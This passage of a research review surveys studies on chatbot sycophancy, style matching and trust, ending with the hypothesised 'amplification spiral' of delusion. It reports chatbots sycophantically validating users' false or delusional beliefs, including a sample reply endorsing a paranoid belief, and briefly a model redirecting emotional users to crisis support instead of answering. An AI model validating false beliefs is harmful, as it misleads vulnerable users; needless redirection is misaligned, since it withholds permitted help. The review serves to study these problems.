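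The model must also remain able to change its answers in response to good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods for reducing sycophancy should preserve this ability. A test could have one user repeat a claim with growing confidence and another make the same claim, then support it with good evidence. A successful model would keep its answer with the first user and change it with the second, while adapting to each user's style.

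These results should hold for styles and conversations that were not in the training data. A model trained on casual and formal messages may have learned only to copy lower case, so the test should include other styles, such as Nigerian Pidgin, messages in capitals or terse notes. The test should also check for exaggeration, since Kou and colleagues' training on dialect made a model overdo Singlish and use dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

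### Whether the training transfers

The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the models' behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better and nearly eliminated its misbehaviour in the fictional ones. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

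These experiments suggest a way to improve the antibiotics examples, although they were not about sycophancy. Besides giving the same answer to users with different views, some replies could explain why the answer stays the same. For instance, a user might ask how to tell a friend that their business plan won't work, and the model could advise being kind about the friend's effort and clear about the flaw. Whether training on such advice would make the model itself correct users more often is untested.

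Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from a team that studies these models closely. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on cases like the test didn't carry over to the audits. The successful transfer in *Teaching Claude Why* shows that training can have broader effects, but not that developers can rely on it to do so.

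Unwanted effects of training can spread more easily than wanted ones. Ibrahim and colleagues' models learned to be warm from ordinary chats and then made more mistakes on medical questions, although nobody had trained them to. So developers can't assume a narrow set of style examples will have only narrow effects.

To test whether the training carried over to emotional messages, Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each of 1,664 questions. The original Llama's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering. After the training with varied tones, the score fell only from 50% to 46%. But it also fell by only 4 points after the training on warm answers, so practice on medical questions probably mattered more than the choice of tone. Varied tones did seem to help DeepSeek,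 since the version trained on them was the only one that did not get worse when the user was emotional.

Long conversations may be the hardest case. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, 99% of the most severe failures came after the first reply, but the examples in sets like the one about antibiotics each contain only one reply. Some of the training conversations should therefore be longer. In one, the casual user might insist three times that antibiotics work on flu, becoming more irritated each time, while the model stays casual and gives the same answer. In another, the user might reveal that a doctor has also diagnosed a bacterial chest infection, and the model should then change its advice. The developer could then calculate the mirroring score and the convergence ratio after the first, fifth and twentieth messages, using subjects and styles not used in training.

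## Checking how style and agreement each affect users

A model trained to match its users' style without mirroring their beliefs will still make ordinary mistakes. If people believe those mistakes more readily when they come in a familiar style, removing belief mirroring is not enough. Developers can only find out whether this happens by testing the model on people.

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how style could have this effect. It treats a chatbot's statements as testimony that people weigh against what they already believe. For example, someone who trusts their existing belief three times as much as the chatbot would move a quarter of the way towards its claim, and someone who trusts the two equally would move halfway. Tone, memory and mirroring could change how much weight people give the chatbot, even if its claims stay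 the same.

### Accepting wrong answers

No published experiment appears to have matched a chatbot's style to each user and then measured whether people accepted its mistakes. The closest experiment tested a warm tone. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. About half the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" All participants could search the web.

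When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy on those questions, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's answer often picked another wrong one. Warmth also had no significant effect on whether people checked other sources.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. But the estimated effect for correct answers was almost as large, at 1.9 times the odds of agreeing, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more trusting in general. The analysis also adjusted for how confident people were and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer, so warmth could have affected the ratings, which makes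 the estimate less reliable.

A formal style might make people less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), participants followed 58.7% of the chatbots' wrong answers to fairly clear-cut health questions, but only 9.1% of those from a chatbot with the formal style of a health department. They still followed 90.5% of its correct answers. However, a health department is also a different kind of source, so the formal wording may not explain the difference. The 9.1% could also come from as few as 11 wrong answers, of which participants followed one.

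To test the effect of style matching itself, researchers could show each participant answers written either in that participant's style or in another's, keeping the content the same. Half the answers should be wrong. The table shows two possible results.

| Invented example | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant's style | 70% | 40% |
| Own style, result A | 80% | 50% |
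| Own style, result B | 80% | 40% |

In result B, matching helps people accept correct answers and does no harm. In result A, it makes them accept both correct and wrong answers more often. If the model is right 95% of the time, people would accept 95 more correct answers and 5 more wrong ones for every 1,000 it gives. That may be worthwhile for pub quiz questions but not for drug doses.

### Agreement with the same tone instructions

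Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), who include the team behind the warmth-training experiment, tested agreement while trying to keep style fixed. In May 2026, they reported five studies with 3,075 participants in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Participants mostly discussed personal problems with versions of GPT-4o. A sycophantic version supported the user's views, a neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and in two of the studies a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

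The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference | Participants in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Felt recognised and validated | 0.73 higher | 391 |
| Felt understood and cared for | 0.54 higher | 391 |
| Felt clear about what to do next | 0.39 higher | 391 |
| Received useful information | No significant difference | 391 |
| Felt they had talked about the problem enough | 0.26 higher | 592 |
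| Expected more effort to be understood by a friend, relative or partner | 0.18 higher | 592 |
| Satisfaction with their social interactions over three weeks | 0.20 lower | 1,364 |

The last row comes from a study in which people had 12 conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, while a control group used no chatbot. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. In another study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

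These effects of agreement are small to moderate, but style may have contributed to them. GPT-4o tends to affirm users without being told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues passed the neutral replies through the model again to remove affirming language. This could also have removed phrases like "that sounds really hard", which express sympathy but don't endorse anything. The neutral replies may therefore have been less warm, even though the instructions on tone were identical.

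The neutral version is still useful because without one it is unclear whether agreement or criticism caused an effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version treated the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. People who used the supportive version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

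Some of that difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But blaming someone else is different from thinking you are right, so the two results don't directly conflict.

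### Friendly agreement and plain agreement

Cheng and colleagues also varied agreement and style independently. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the poster. Each person then read a reply that told them they were in the right or in the wrong, written in either a machine-like style or the tone of a close friend.

Agreement raised people's ratings of how right they were by 2.04 points and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45. The friendly style had no significant effect on either. This is the best evidence that what a chatbot endorses matters more than its tone, at least when people are judging a conflict.

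Style did affect how people felt about the chatbot. The regression estimates imply that agreement increased moral trust (belief in the chatbot's honesty and good intentions) by 0.61 points when the reply was machine-like but hardly at all when it was friendly. Agreement also made people more willing to use the chatbot again, by 0.83 points with the machine-like style and 0.26 with the friendly one.

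In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern when 224 people discussed driverless cars with GPT-4o. The chatbot either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. The table shows how authentic participants found it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's view |
|---|---|---|
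| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement seemed less authentic with compliments than without them, and perceived authenticity was associated with trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one sign of approval but become suspicious when they get several at once.

If that is right, a developer who removes the flattery but leaves the belief mirroring could make the mirroring more convincing. However, the complimentary chatbot's instructions included "You're absolutely right!" as an example of praise, so even the version that presented both sides may sometimes have seemed to agree. Participants also rated the complimentary and neutral chatbots almost equally friendly, at 4.97 and 4.81. Neither experiment adapted the tone to the individual, so the results can't show whether a matched style would arouse suspicion or avoid it.

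### Approval and changes of opinion

Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether a model has influenced their beliefs. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to prioritise accuracy, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. After repeated challenges from a simulated user, the version told to prioritise accuracy answered 81.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

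But when 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day week, they liked the accurate version least. They rated its respectfulness 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and trusted it less than the ordinary version (3.73 against 4.26). The ordinary version scored about as well as either sycophantic one, so making it more sycophantic would not have increased approval.

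People changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. In a separate task, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

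Naveed and Fain point out that they did not separate agreement from tone. People may have disliked the accurate version because it disagreed with them or because it sounded colder. Recent models also sounded colder when Pulipaka and colleagues told them to put accuracy first. Testing an equally accurate version that matched each user's style would help distinguish these two explanations.

People can also lose trust in a model that mirrors their mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those given factually sycophantic answers relied on the model 58% of the time. Their reported trust fell by the end of the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. A sycophantic factual error may be easier to notice than a one-sided view of an argument with a flatmate.

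Spoken conversations provide further evidence that approval and persuasion don't always go together. For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues recruited 616 people, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to defend one of these views or gave it none. People moved towards "not far enough" by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when the model defended that view, and towards "too far" by 0.38 points when it defended that one. They also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned view.

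A judge model then labelled each conversation as sycophantic or not. People in the sycophantic conversations felt better, felt more aligned with the model and found it more persuasive than people in the other conversations did, but their opinions did not change more.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. The average change could also hide an effect, since reinforcing existing views would move people on opposite sides in opposite directions. A more relevant test is whether sycophancy made people's original opinions more extreme. The estimated effect was slightly in the other direction and not statistically significant, so there is no sign of reinforcement. But the sycophancy label also covered softened disagreement, so the test doesn't isolate belief mirroring.

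### When users adapt to the chatbot

Users may also change how they write in response to the chatbot, though studies of ordinary ChatGPT logs suggest that they adapt less than the chatbot does. In a long experiment, a model that matches its user may end up matching a style it helped to create, so researchers should measure each person's style before the first reply.

In short tasks, a chatbot's style seems to have a limited effect on users. In *Mind the Style*, people did a navigation task with a friendly chatbot, a direct chatbot, or written directions and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot adapted to its style only in some features of their language. The friendly chatbot produced higher satisfaction and was associated with more success than the direct one, but people with written directions did best. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people were confused, so tone may not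 explain its advantage.

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams over five weeks, with data from 48 students. Each team worked with an AI teammate that either challenged quick agreement or encouraged quieter members to speak. From the first session, students used more social language with the encouraging teammate. They may have been accommodating its style, but a request to include someone also calls for a reply about people.

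Students rated the supportive teammate less helpful than the challenging one in every session. But teams with the supportive teammate gave lower ratings of how well they worked together at the start, and higher ratings by the end. A developer who tested either teammate for only one session could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect on the team.

### The amplification spiral

The most serious concern about long conversations is that a chatbot might help someone build a delusion. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes that three behaviours may combine in an "amplification spiral". In this spiral, the chatbot repeats the user's wording and grammar (linguistic alignment), creates new content from the user's ideas and history (hyperpersonalised generation), and validates the user without testing their beliefs against reality (sycophancy).

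Suppose a frightened user writes, "3 white vans on my road today. same as tues. theyre watching me". A chatbot could do any of the three without the others:

- **Linguistic alignment:** "3 vans is a lot. could be roadworks tho. is anyone with you?"
- **Hyperpersonalised generation:** "Tuesday was also the day you complained to your landlord, which may be relevant."
- **Sycophancy:** "You are right. They are watching you."

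The first reply matches the user's style while offering an ordinary explanation. Only the last reply endorses the user's belief, but the second is also dangerous because it gives the user a new reason to hold that belief. A test for explicit agreement alone would miss the second reply.

Augustin and colleagues stress that the three behaviours are distinct and that the spiral is a hypothesis. They note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and they suggest that sycophancy may matter most. Their evidence that chatbots match users' style comes mainly from studies of ordinary dialogue. For people with delusions, they rely on hints, such as a chatbot that switched to short sentences when a user panicked. They say it is still unknown whether closer matching makes delusions more likely.

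Augustin and colleagues describe a study by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users with delusions. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. Conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. The chatbots also often rephrased and extended what users said. Augustin and colleagues read this as possible support for linguistic alignment, but a chatbot can rephrase someone's idea in a completely different style.

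In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to study how delusions developed over time in what appear to be the same logs. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted much better than one in which users mainly drove the delusions. Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots had a longer-lasting influence on users. Chatbots' earlier messages also strongly predicted their later ones, which could keep a delusion going even if the user began to doubt it.

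This is evidence of the order in which delusional messages appeared, which a count can't provide. It doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, since something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could have made a user's condition worse. The two studies also seem to share the same 19 people, so they don't independently confirm each other. As described, neither study compared these users with people who chatted just as much without developing delusions, or separated the effect of matching style from the effect of agreement.

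According to Augustin and colleagues, a much larger study by Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand, mainly through sycophantic validation. That rate counts conversations rather than people, and it doesn't show how many users went on to hold a false belief.

Testing the spiral would require eight versions of a chatbot, one for each combination of the three behaviours switched on or off. If the behaviours amplify each other, the version with all three should strengthen false beliefs by more than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, but they could begin with simulated users. They could then study volunteers who hold harmless mistaken beliefs, such as that bats are blind, and correct those beliefs at the end.
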